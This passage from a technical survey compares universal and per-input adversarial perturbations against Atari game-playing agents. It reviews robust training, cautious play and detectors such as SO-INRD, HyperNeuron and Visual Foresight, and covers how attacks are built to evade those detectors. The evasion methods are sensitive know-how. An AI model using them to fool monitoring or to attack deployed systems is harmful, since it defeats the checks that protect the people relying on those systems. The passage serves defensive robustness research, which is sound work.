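Robustness can reduce performance when there is no attack. In Freeway, the agent trained with convex relaxation scored 30 without an attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary agent. Zhang and colleagues also constructed a three-state problem in which the adversary can show the agent any state. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while choosing at random has a value of 50 in both cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that such conflicts are rare. They prove that the ordinary optimal policy is also the most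 robust, provided that perturbations never make a state look like one whose best action is different. The three-state problem violates that condition, but faint changes to a game screen may well satisfy it.

### Pong and Freeway beyond the training bound

Tekgul and Marchal downloaded agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained with a perturbation bound of 1/255 and attacked them at larger bounds. The agents read one frame at a time, so UAP-S and UAP-O are the same attack. The table gives average returns over ten games, where "fixed" covers UAP, OSFW and OSFW(U).

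| Bound | Multiple of training bound | Pong, FGSM | Pong, fixed | Freeway, FGSM | Freeway, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | -14.6 | -20.5 to -21.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 to 30.0 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | -21.0 | -20.6 to -21.0 | 21.1 | 20.9 to 21.1 |

Tekgul and Marchal cite this as evidence that known defences weaken against universal perturbations, but perturbation size explains the SA-MDP results better. Every bound in the table exceeds the one used in training, so none of these failures contradicts the guarantee. In Pong, the defence also collapses against FGSM, and in Freeway the fixed attacks do about as much damage as FGSM at every bound.

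Only the Pong result at 0.02 suggests a difference, and the evidence is weak. The agent lost nine of its ten games under FGSM and all ten under each fixed attack, and its returns under FGSM varied widely, with a standard deviation of 8.8. If the difference is real, a better search for the perturbation can't fully explain it, because OSFW(U), like FGSM, takes a single gradient step. Applying the same perturbation in every state might explain it, as in CartPole.

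Isolating the effect of universality would require training an agent at 0.02 and comparing fixed perturbations with a strong per-input attack at the same bound. But Tekgul and Marchal report that training at higher bounds led to poor performance. A policy that resists changes of 0.02 should still be possible in Pong, because the ball is much brighter than the background and a change that small could not hide it.

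### Training against universal perturbations

A defender worried only about fixed perturbations could train against those alone by computing some universal perturbations, adding them to the training data and retraining the network. Tekgul and Marchal object that an attacker can easily compute a new universal perturbation against the retrained network, and cite the original study of universal perturbations. Mummadi and colleagues agree that such retraining helps only slightly. They suspect that the network learns to resist the particular perturbations in the training data, which stay the same while the network changes.

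Their alternative, shared adversarial training, computes new perturbations at every step. It divides each batch of training images into small groups and uses PGD to find one perturbation per group that raises the group's average loss. With one image per group, this is ordinary adversarial training, which guards against many perturbations that a universal attacker could never use. Larger groups bring the training loss closer to the loss under a universal perturbation, with almost no extra computation. The method also caps the loss on each image, because otherwise the perturbation would tend to cause high-confidence errors on a few images and leave the others correctly classified.

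Mummadi and colleagues then computed new universal perturbations against each trained network, so their results account for the retraining objection. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a perturbation of 14.9 on the 0 to 255 scale was needed to make an undefended network misclassify 75% of images. Shared training with groups of 64 raised the required perturbation to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 when accuracy was allowed to fall from 93% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 of these figures at the same accuracy. An attacker can still find a universal perturbation that works, but it has to be much larger and is easier to see.

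Networks that resisted fixed perturbations were less resistant to per-input ones. The attacker perturbed images of street scenes to try to make a pixel-labelling network output a scene the attacker had chosen. The table gives the smallest perturbations that succeeded.

| Training | Per-input | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Mummadi and colleagues explain that a per-input perturbation can both erase details of the original image and add misleading ones, while a universal perturbation can only add misleading details because the attacker does not know what the image will contain. This explanation may not apply as well to games, where much of the screen stays the same and a fixed pattern could weaken those parts.

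*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) describes a defence that avoids computing universal perturbations. It treats the activity of a layer's neurons as probabilities $p_k$ and calculates their entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when a few neurons dominate. Universal perturbations sharply lowered this entropy in the deeper layers of image classifiers, so the method alters clean images to lower it and retrains the network to label both the clean and altered images correctly. The method uses at most 5% of the original training data.

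Across seven classifiers, this reduced the average success rate of attacks aimed at a chosen label from 79% to 3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. The retraining objection applies here too, because an attacker who knew the method could look for a universal perturbation that kept the entropy normal, and the defence would have to withstand that attack. Applying the defence to a policy would also require a substitute for the correct labels, such as the actions the policy chooses in clean states.

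### Changes in brightness

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) argues that robust training can make policies more fragile. The study applied simple changes to the screen, such as blurring, small rotations and shifts in brightness and contrast, to ordinary agents and to agents trained with SA-MDP regularisation or a related method, RADIAL. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 made the robustly trained policies collapse but barely affected the ordinary ones.

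Raising the brightness adds the same number to every pixel, so it is a universal perturbation. Korkmaz does not state the scale, but judging by the values, it is probably 0 to 255. In that case, the damaging range starts at about three times the usual training bound of 1/255, which fits the collapse in Pong between 0.01 and 0.02. The guarantee therefore still holds, but outside the bound, robust training seems to have removed some weaknesses found in ordinary agents and created another.

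Korkmaz suggests that robust training concentrates on the fine-grained patterns that standard attacks produce and neglects broad changes such as brightness. The study's other results are more mixed and do not support the general claim that ordinary policies are more robust. With larger changes in brightness and contrast, all three kinds of agent lost nearly all of their performance in Pong. In BankHeist, blurring reduced the SA-MDP agent's score by less than 1% on Korkmaz's impact scale, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent.

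### Choosing cautiously during play

Pessimistic Q-learning accepts that the observation may be false. The agent keeps a set $M_t$ of true states that are consistent with what it has observed and done so far. For each action, it finds the lowest value across these candidates, and then it takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$\pi(\tilde{s}_t) = \arg\max_a \min_{m \in M_t \cap B(\tilde{s}_t)} Q(m,a)$$

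Here $\tilde{s}_t$ is the perturbed observation. The original method uses this cautious rule during both training and play. Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two uses separately and found that most of the robustness came from using the rule during play. In CartPole, they applied it to ordinary networks with no further training. The agents kept the full score of 500 under random noise and under a random search for harmful perturbations, both limited to a size of 0.05. The same networks averaged about 300 when they took the top-valued action.

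A fixed perturbation may weaken one part of this defence. The agent narrows its set of candidates by combining successive observations, which works best when the errors vary. Suppose an agent at position 2.0 moves 0.5 to the right at each step, and the attacker can shift its reading by up to 0.25. If the attacker always adds 0.25, the first reading is 2.25, which puts the agent between 2.0 and 2.5. After the move, that range becomes 2.5 to 3.0. The second reading, 2.75, gives the same range, so it rules out no positions. If the attacker instead subtracts 0.25 the second time, the reading is 2.25, which allows only positions from 2.0 to 2.5, so the true position, 2.5, is the only one that fits both readings.

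The true position stays in the set either way, so the agent is still protected against the worst case, but it has to be more cautious than necessary. The CartPole results don't show a clear disadvantage. At a bound of 0.05, the cautious agents averaged 429 under the worst constant shift and 419 under the step-by-step attack. In the two-agent test, the constant shift lowered the score to 140 at a bound of 0.10 and to 9 at 0.15.

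The rule also has drawbacks that robust training avoids. Each decision in CartPole took about 34 times as long, and the agent needed an exact model of how the cart and pole move. On a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal, the rule's caution lowered the average return from 7 to -687 when there was no attack, because in most episodes the agent wandered until it ran out of time.

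## Detectors that examine one observation at a time

A detector only has to identify whether an observation has been altered, whereas robust training and cautious play try to keep the agent's actions sound even when observations are perturbed. The simplest detectors examine each observation on its own, while others compare each frame with a prediction made from earlier frames.

Researchers designed most of these single-state detectors on the premise that an attacker searches near one input until the network makes a mistake, and that this search tends to end at an unusual point, where small further changes affect the network differently than they would at a clean input. A universal perturbation does not come from a search around the state it is added to, so the premise may not hold.

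### Squeezing the input or adding noise

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposes running the network on both the original input and a simplified copy, for example one with fewer grey levels or smoothed details. If the outputs differ by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) found this method effective against attacks that search for the smallest possible perturbation, but its detection rate fell as low as 33% against FGSM, PGD and a related attack.

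Rounding the grey levels would erase a faint fixed pattern as easily as a faint per-input one, so universality alone should not defeat squeezing, but a larger perturbation might. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that earlier universal perturbations for photographs had a bound of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, while per-input attacks often needed only 2. In Atari games, both kinds of attack work at a bound of 0.01, so squeezing may not face this disadvantage there.

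Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, used random noise instead of a simplified copy. They conjectured that common attacks "overfit to specifics of x", where $x$ is the image under attack. If so, noise should partly undo the attack and push the network's output back towards the true label, though usually not all the way. Let $y$ be the label the network gives to $x$, let $z$ be another label, and let $f_y$ and $f_z$ be the network's scores for them. The test measures how much the noise $\eta$ favours $z$ over $y$:

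$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \left[f_z(x+\eta) - f_y(x+\eta)\right] - \left[f_z(x) - f_y(x)\right]$$

The test averages $g$ over many noise samples and standardises the result against clean images for the same pair of labels. It flags the image if the standardised result exceeds a threshold for any $z$. On CIFAR-10, it caught 94% to 99% of images attacked with PGD, with false positive rates of 0.2% to 1.4%.

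This conjecture looks doubtful for a universal perturbation $r$. Adding noise $\eta$ to the attacked image $x + r$ gives the same result as adding $r$ to the noisy image $x + \eta$. If $r$ fools the network on most images, it will probably fool it on the noisy image too, so the noise will undo little of the attack's effect. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a finding that supports this argument. When an image carries a universal perturbation, the network's scores correlate strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and only weakly with its scores for the clean image.

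Roth and colleagues tried to get past their own test by computing each perturbation from the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image. They did not test universal perturbations, but each of these is in effect universal for its 100 copies. The detection rate fell to between 71% and 81%, even though the false positive rate was higher, at 2.8% to 4.5%. This suggests that universal perturbations would also be harder to detect in a game, but not how much harder, because noisy copies of one image are much more alike than different moments in a game.

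### How SO-INRD measures curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, developed a single-state detector specifically for policies. They call it SO-INRD, for second-order identification of non-robust directions. It starts from a cost that compares the policy's action probabilities with a target distribution $\tau$:

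$$J(s,\tau) = -\sum_a \tau(a)\log \pi(a|s)$$

The detector uses a target distribution that puts all its weight on $a^*$, the action to which the policy gives the highest probability in the state $s$ it receives. The loss is then $-\log \pi(a^*|s)$, which measures the policy's uncertainty about that action. It is about 0.11 when the policy gives $a^*$ a probability of 90%, and 0.69 when the probability is 50%.

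Next, the detector takes a small step in a direction based on the gradient of this cost:

$$\eta(s) = h\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J(s,\tau))}{\|\nabla_s J(s,\tau)\|_2}$$

Here $h$ is a small constant. The gradient predicts how much the cost should change over this step if the cost surface were flat, like a tilted board. The detector's statistic is the difference between the actual cost and this prediction:

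$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta,\tau) - \left[J(s,\tau) + \nabla_s J(s,\tau)\cdot\eta\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^\top \nabla_s^2 J(s,\tau)\,\eta$$

If the cost is 0.50 and the gradient predicts a rise to 0.70, but the actual cost after the step is 0.60, then $\mathcal{L}$ is -0.10. The surface bends downwards when $\mathcal{L}$ is negative and upwards when it is positive. The Hessian matrix, $\nabla_s^2 J$, contains the second derivatives, which describe the curvature in every direction. For an Atari state it would have almost 800 million entries, so the detector measures the curvature in only one direction. This takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the network.

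To calibrate the detector, the defender lets the agent play without an attack and records the mean $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the statistic. During later play, the detector flags a state if

$$|\mathcal{L}(s) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}| > t\,\sigma$$

The defender chooses $t$ to give the desired false positive rate, such as 1% of clean states. This calibration uses no attack examples, so the detector isn't tuned to any particular attack.

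Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested a simpler, first-order version called FO-INRD. It adds random noise to the state and measures how much the cost changes, without subtracting the change predicted by the gradient. This makes it similar to the odds test.

### Why an attack should leave a trace in the curvature

Suppose an attacker starts from a clean state $s_0$ and looks for a nearby state in which the policy prefers a wrong action. If $\tau$ now puts all its weight on that action, the attacker wants $J(s,\tau)$ to be small without moving far from $s_0$. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen model this as minimising

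$$f(s) = J(s,\tau) + D_{s_0}(s)$$

where $D_{s_0}$ is a penalty that grows with distance from $s_0$. They assume that the attack ends at a local minimum $s^*$ of $f$, which means that no small move from $s^*$ lowers the total. If the attack succeeds, the policy prefers the attacker's action in $s^*$, so the detector calculates the same cost $J$ that the attacker minimised.

Their Proposition 3.4 limits how sharply $J$ can bend downwards at such a point. If the curvature of $D_{s_0}$ is at most $c$ in every direction, then

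$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\nabla_s^2 J(s^*,\tau)\right) \ge -c$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, is the curvature in the direction where $J$ bends downwards most. For the proof, let $u$ be the unit vector in that direction. Along $u$, the curvature of $f$ is the curvature of $J$, which is $\lambda_{\min}$, plus the curvature of the penalty, which is at most $c$. At a local minimum, $f$ cannot bend downwards in any direction, so

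$$\lambda_{\min} + c \;\ge\; u^\top \nabla_s^2 f(s^*)\,u \;\ge\; 0$$

Subtracting $c$ gives the result. If $J$ curved downwards more sharply than the penalty curved upwards, the attacker could lower the total by moving a little further, so the search would not have stopped there.

No such limit applies to clean states, because training adjusts the network's weights over many states and does not search for a state where the cost is low. The proposition does not prove that clean states have strong negative curvature, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that they did in their experiments. $\mathcal{L}$ was generally negative and varied little in clean states, and it was clearly larger in attacked states.

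### Detection rates in seven games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested the detectors on agents trained with a variant of DQN in seven Atari games, including Pong. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%. The ranges run from the worst game to the best.

| Attack | SO-INRD, all games | SO-INRD, Pong | FO-INRD, all games | Odds test, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.994–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.413–0.990 | 0.264–0.911 |
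| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.910–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.470–0.991 | 0.499–0.929 |
| Nesterov momentum | 0.865–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.574–0.997 | 0.517–0.925 |
| DeepFool | 0.860–0.996 | 0.889 | 0.268–0.936 | 0.234–0.611 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.713–0.988 | 0.850 | 0.119–0.785 | 0.004–0.118 |
| Elastic net | 0.687–0.943 | 0.736 | 0.212–0.743 | 0.014–0.210 |

SO-INRD had the highest rate in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The odds test almost never caught the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the action. On CIFAR-10, however, Roth and colleagues had used the test to detect 92% of such attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%. A detector's performance on photographs is therefore a poor guide to its performance on a policy.

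The proposition does not fully explain these results. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises a loss plus a distance penalty, almost exactly as the proof assumes, yet it is one of the two hardest attacks for SO-INRD to catch. FGSM does not meet the proof's assumption, since it takes a single step and need not end at a local minimum, but SO-INRD catches nearly all FGSM perturbations. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that limiting the distance from the clean state makes FGSM and DeepFool solve a similar problem implicitly. Perturbation size may also matter, since the Carlini and Wagner and elastic net attacks minimise it.

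### Attacks designed to evade the detector

Tramèr and colleagues had already defeated the odds test with their feature-matching technique, here by making the network's scores for an adversarial input imitate those for a clean input of another class. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that they criticised the test for assuming that what worked on certain adversarial examples would work on all of them.

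Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen repeated this attack in six of the seven games, leaving out Pong. The odds test flagged between 0.6% and 1.6% of attacked states, about the same as its 1% false positive rate, so it could no longer tell attacked states from normal ones. SO-INRD still caught between 86% and 99%, because matching the network's scores at one point does not make the cost surface around that point look normal.

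They then targeted SO-INRD directly by adding its statistic to the Carlini and Wagner objective:

$$\min_{s'}\; c' J(s') + \|s' - s\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(s')$$

Here $J$ is the objective that the Carlini and Wagner attack minimises, and the constants $c'$ and $\lambda$ set how much weight the attacker gives to changing the action and to avoiding detection. This attack lowered SO-INRD's true positive rate to between 0.381 (Seaquest) and 0.849 (RoadRunner); the rate in Pong was 0.712. The corresponding attack on FO-INRD averaged the loss over 50 noise samples and lowered the detector's true positive rate to between 0.097 and 0.621.

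These figures cover only settings that reduced the attack's impact by at most 10%, a limit the experimenters set because perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. An attacker willing to accept a weaker attack could probably evade the detector more often. But the search used up to 30,000 steps for each perturbation, which would take 39 seconds at the 1.3 ms per gradient that Tekgul and Marchal measured in Pong, far too long to run during play.

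### What changes when one pattern serves many states

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did not test universal perturbations, so any claim about them has to rest on the proof. The relevant step is the assumption that the attacker has minimised the cost in one state. An attacker who wants a fixed pattern optimises an average instead. Wang and colleagues, for instance, computed the universal perturbation in their comparison by maximising the expected loss over a store of recorded frames. In the notation of SO-INRD, such an attacker minimises

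$$F(r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} J(s_i + r,\tau_i) + D(r)$$

where $\tau_i$ is the wrong action the attacker wants in state $s_i$, and $D$ penalises large patterns. The same proof works, but it gives a weaker result:

$$\lambda_{\min}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_s^2 J(s_i + r,\tau_i)\right) \ge -c$$

This limits the curvature of the average cost but not the curvature in each state. Suppose the attacker uses two states, and in some direction the cost has a curvature of +3 in one and -3 in the other. The average curvature is 0, which satisfies the limit for any $c$. But if the attacker searched on a single state and $c$ were 1, the proposition would rule out a curvature of -3 at the end of the search.

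If the attacker moves the pattern by 0.1 in that direction, the curvature raises the loss by 0.015 in one state and lowers it by 0.015 in the other, while the penalty adds 0.005. The slopes cancel at a minimum, so the move raises the total by 0.005 and the search stops, although an attacker concerned only with the state whose curvature is -3 would keep going. That state can therefore have the strong negative curvature that SO-INRD associates with clean states.

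The proof provides no guarantee for individual states under a universal perturbation, but the detector may still work. In the example, the curvature of +3 in the other state is what SO-INRD is designed to detect, and a fixed perturbation would be applied to many states of both kinds during a game. Successive game states are also very similar, so their curvatures may also be similar. If the curvatures were identical, the limit on the average would apply to each state.

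Research on image classifiers gives another reason to doubt that opposite curvatures are common. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) proves that universal perturbations exist when the decision boundary curves the same way, in the same directions, around many inputs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) reports that such perturbations lie mostly in shared directions of high curvature. These results are not conclusive for SO-INRD, which measures the curvature of the cost in one direction at the attacked state.

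SO-INRD also depends on the size of the gradient, not just on curvature. It divides its step by the length of the gradient, so it takes longer steps where the gradient is small, and two states with the same curvature can have different values of $\mathcal{L}$. An attack that changed the size of the gradient could therefore trigger the detector regardless of its effect on curvature. The methods for making fixed patterns also resemble attacks that SO-INRD detects well. OSFW(U) takes a single gradient step, as FGSM does, but uses an averaged gradient, and the UAP algorithm adds up DeepFool corrections.

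The attacker's greater advantage may be time to prepare. An attacker cannot run thirty thousand steps per state during play, but could run that many beforehand on one pattern, with the average of $\mathcal{L}$ included in the objective. The pattern would have to keep the statistic normal in most states at once, which might be difficult or might make the attack much weaker. Nobody seems to have published a test of SO-INRD against any fixed perturbation, whether or not it was designed to evade detection. Tekgul and Marchal discuss feature squeezing and other image detectors, but the existing defences they tested were SA-MDP and a method based on predicted frames.

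Skipping perturbed observations is a common response to detecting them, but it would fail against a universal perturbation even if the detector were perfect. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes detection as a way to skip these observations when the agent does not need to act on every one. This works if an attacker perturbs only some frames, but a universal perturbation is on every frame, so the agent would have nothing left to act on.

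### Detectors that benefit from a repeated pattern

A fixed perturbation looks the same every time, a weakness that per-input perturbations may lack. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on equal numbers of clean and attacked images to recognise attacks from the activity in one layer of an image classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network distinguished clean from attacked images with at least 80% accuracy for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Guessing would give 50%.

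Metzen and colleagues argued that a detector like this can only generalise to new images if perturbations have something in common. They took universal perturbations as a hint of such regularities, but thought that per-input attacks might still select irregularly from many possible perturbations. Their results suggest that the attacks they tested did not. They did not test the detector on universal perturbations. A detector should be easy to train to recognise one known pattern, but an attacker can compute another that points in an almost unrelated direction. Whether the detector would recognise the new pattern depends on whether different patterns change the network's internal activations in similar ways.

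An attacker who knew the trained detector could also evade it. When Metzen and colleagues optimised perturbations against the classifier and the detector together, the detector did little better than guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. Training the detector on attacks of this kind as they were generated brought its accuracy back above 70%.

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built a detector for universal perturbations in particular. They reasoned that a pattern must activate parts of the network strongly if it is to override the content of many different images. Their detector, HyperNeuron, works in four steps:

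1. It averages the activity of each feature map in one chosen layer, where a feature map is the layer's response to one kind of visual detail across the whole image.
2. It compares each average with its mean and standard deviation on clean images.
3. It averages the largest of these standardised deviations.
4. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold.

HyperNeuron can work even when the attacker hasn't searched around one particular image. The more images a pattern has to fool, the more visible its effect should be, and the experiments largely supported this. At a bound of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, one pattern made a standard classifier mislabel 84% of photographs. HyperNeuron's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it scores a random attacked image above a random clean one, was 0.95. Patterns that were harder to detect tended to fool the classifier on far fewer images.

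At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector reduced the average share of attacked images that went undetected and were misclassified from 80% to 14%. It added about half a millisecond per image, which is fast enough for a game. The false positive rate is less suitable, since it would cause a false alarm roughly every 1.3 seconds in Pong.

Co and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation with a penalty for activity above the clean average. On average, it achieved 53% of the success rate that an ordinary universal perturbation had without HyperNeuron. Evading the detector weakened the perturbation, so HyperNeuron still limited the damage, but less than it did against attackers who were unaware of it.

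No one appears to have tested HyperNeuron on a policy. It might struggle to detect the faint patterns that work against policies. A bound of 0.01, about a third of the bound in the photograph example, is enough to ruin an agent's score in Pong. But HyperNeuron can detect even fainter patterns in some networks. Co and colleagues also tested it on a network that finds advertisements on web pages. A pattern with a bound of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.004, halved the number of advertisements the network found, and HyperNeuron detected the attack almost perfectly.

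Katzir and Elovici (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*, used a different trace that also doesn't depend on how the attacker found the perturbation. An attacked image should resemble its original class in the network's early layers and the wrong class in its later ones. Their detector labels the activity in each layer by comparing it with clean images, then checks how likely the sequence of labels is. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.95 against Carlini and Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10. A universal perturbation that changes the label while leaving the image looking much the same must cause a similar switch, but they evaluated only the Carlini and Wagner attack.

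Few studies directly compare detectors on universal perturbations, and those studies use images. *Fast Locally Optimal Detection of Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) compared a statistical test with a detector based on a network trained to remove the perturbation. The statistical test was more accurate and at least 100 times faster. Attribution maps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced a network's decision, may also help detection. In *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024) found that these maps differed clearly between clean and universally perturbed images, but they then designed universal perturbations to fool the classifier and manipulate the maps at the same time.

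*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two newer single-input detectors, EPS-AD and Layer Regression, on policy inputs from Pong, Seaquest and Qbert. Each detector examined 1,000 attacked states for each attack method, and the paper concludes that its own attack can evade both detectors.

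## Detectors that compare an observation with a prediction

A detector that examines each observation on its own doesn't use the predictability of a game. In Pong, the ball travels in a straight line until it hits something, the agent's paddle moves as instructed, and the rest of the screen hardly changes. A program can therefore predict the next frame quite accurately from recent frames and actions, and a large difference between the predicted and observed frames may indicate an attack. After an alarm, the agent can also act on the predicted frame instead of the observed one.

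Comparing an observation with a prediction only works if the attack has not already affected the prediction. Under a universal perturbation, the earlier frames contain the same pattern as the current one, and the predictor may treat the pattern as part of the scene.

### How Visual Foresight works

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, built the first detector of this kind for policies. At each decision, it works in four steps:

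1. A frame predictor $G$ takes the last $m$ observations and the actions that followed them, and predicts the current observation: $\hat{x}_t = G(x_{t-m}, \dots, x_{t-1}, a_{t-m}, \dots, a_{t-1})$.
2. The policy computes its action probabilities twice, once with the observed frame $x_t$ and once with the predicted frame $\hat{x}_t$.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives their $\ell_1$ distance: $D = \sum_a |\pi(a|x_t) - \pi(a|\hat{x}_t)|$.
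4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold $H$, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame.

Suppose the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.9 and "down" 0.1 for the predicted frame, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the observed frame. Then $D$ is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a maximum of 2. Because the detector compares actions instead of pixels, it can ignore a slightly blurred prediction that leads to the same action and respond to a perturbation too faint to see.

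The predictor is a neural network that compresses the past frames, combines the result with the action and predicts the next frame. Lin and colleagues trained one for each game on a million frames of the agent's play, with 30% of the actions chosen at random. They used no attacked frames in training, so the method isn't specific to any particular attack.

During an attack, the predictor may receive perturbed frames. Lin and colleagues assumed that these frames would barely affect it because they are "crafted to fool the policy, not the visual foresight module".

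### Tests against per-input attacks

Lin and colleagues tested the method on DQN agents in five Atari games: Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. They used FGSM, an iterated version of it and the Carlini and Wagner attack, all with a bound of 0.003, which is less than one grey level. In the detection test, the attacker perturbed each time step with probability 0.5. They counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action as attacks, because including failed attempts could have made the detectors look better than they were.

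Visual Foresight generally achieved better combinations of precision and recall than three detectors that examine one input at a time. The first used feature squeezing. The second used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a frame and then reconstructs it. The third ran the policy 30 times with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much the results varied.

The experimenters also varied the share of attacked steps from 0% to 100%. Acting on the predicted frame kept the agent's score high even when the attacker perturbed a large share of the steps, while choosing a random action after each alarm did not. In another test, the distance $D$ stayed informative during attacks on 200 consecutive frames.

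How well the detector works depends heavily on the predictor's accuracy. Lin and colleagues saved the Pong predictor at six points during training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and found that the detector identified attacks better with the more accurate versions. They therefore considered the method suitable for games and controlled robotics, where accurate prediction is feasible, but hard to extend to unconstrained physical settings.

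All three attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, so these results do not test the assumption about past frames in its hardest case, where a universal perturbation affects every frame from the start of the episode. The detection test also left many past frames clean. If the predictor reads three earlier frames and the attacker perturbs each with a probability of 0.5, at least one is clean 87.5% of the time.

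Lin and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the defence. They argued that corrupting the predictor would require attacking more time steps, which would make the attacker easier to detect. They also knew of no frame predictor whose output could be an adversarial example for a different network. Neither argument is strong for a universal perturbation, because it is on every frame anyway and the predictor only has to copy a pattern already in its input.

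### Returns under universal perturbations

Tekgul and Marchal built their own version of Visual Foresight, which uses three frames to predict the fourth. They set the alarm threshold to 0.01, aiming for the highest detection rate and the best recovery. The table gives the defended DQN agents' average returns over ten games. Without an attack, these were 21.0 in Pong and 32.0 in Freeway.

| Game | Bound | FGSM | OSFW | UAP-S | UAP-O | OSFW(U) |
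|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.01 | 21.0 | -19.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | -21.0 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 21.0 | -19.7 | 9.4 | 5.3 | -20.5 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 21.0 | -20.0 | 7.6 | -14.1 | -21.0 |
| Freeway | 0.01 | 32.6 | 24.1 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
| Freeway | 0.02 | 32.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 |
| Freeway | 0.05 | 32.6 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 23.9 | 0.0 |

In Pong, the defence completely restored the agent's return under FGSM. Under OSFW(U) at 0.01, the agent still lost every point, just as it did with no defence. Under UAP-S and UAP-O, the agent and its opponent scored about equally.

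Perturbation size cannot explain this difference, because the agent kept its full score under FGSM at a bound of 0.05 but lost every point under OSFW(U) at 0.01. The robustly trained SA-MDP agents failed in Pong under both FGSM and the fixed patterns once the bound reached 0.02. The first agent's results are therefore much better evidence than the SA-MDP results that a fixed perturbation can defeat a defence that stops a per-input one.

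Tekgul and Marchal call Visual Foresight effective against FGSM and UAP-S, but not very effective against OSFW, OSFW(U) and UAP-O. In their results, however, the agent recovered only part of its lost return under UAP-S. In Pong, at a perturbation size of 0.01, the defence restored about half of the points lost to either UAP-S or UAP-O. It did clearly better against UAP-S only at 0.05, where the agent scored 7.6, compared with -14.1 under UAP-O.

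In Freeway, the defence lowered the return from 34 to 32 when there was no attack, probably because false alarms made the agent act on imperfect predictions. At a perturbation size of 0.01, it raised the return under the four attacks that reuse a pattern from 0.5–4.0 to 20.9–25.8. At 0.02, OSFW and OSFW(U) brought the return close to zero despite the defence, but the agent still scored about 25 under the UAP attacks.

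The return sometimes rises as the bound grows. Under UAP-S, it rose from 0.7 at 0.01 to 9.4 at 0.02 in Pong, and from 22.9 at 0.01 to 29.0 at 0.05 in Freeway. These higher figures overstate the protection, because an attacker allowed 0.02 in Pong could still use the 0.01 pattern and hold the return to about 0.7. Tekgul and Marchal optimised their patterns against the undefended agent. A pattern that changes that agent's actions more strongly could also make the observed and predicted frames differ more, which would trigger more alarms.

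### How a predicted frame can carry the perturbation

Suppose every past frame contains the pattern $r$, and the predictor reproduces a fraction $\alpha$ of it. The predicted frame is then the correct frame plus $\alpha r$, and the observed frame is the correct frame plus $r$. Both frames shift the policy's output in the same direction.

The effect on the agent depends on its margin, the value of the right action minus the value of the best wrong one. Suppose the margin is 2 in the clean state and the full pattern shifts it by -3. If the policy responds linearly, the two margins are

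$$\text{observed} = 2 - 3 = -1, \qquad \text{predicted} = 2 - 3\alpha$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the predicted margin is -0.7. The agent would choose a wrong action from either frame, so the substitute action is wrong even if the detector raises an alarm. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the predicted margin is 1.4, and the substitute action is right. The agent recovers only if $\alpha$ is less than two thirds.

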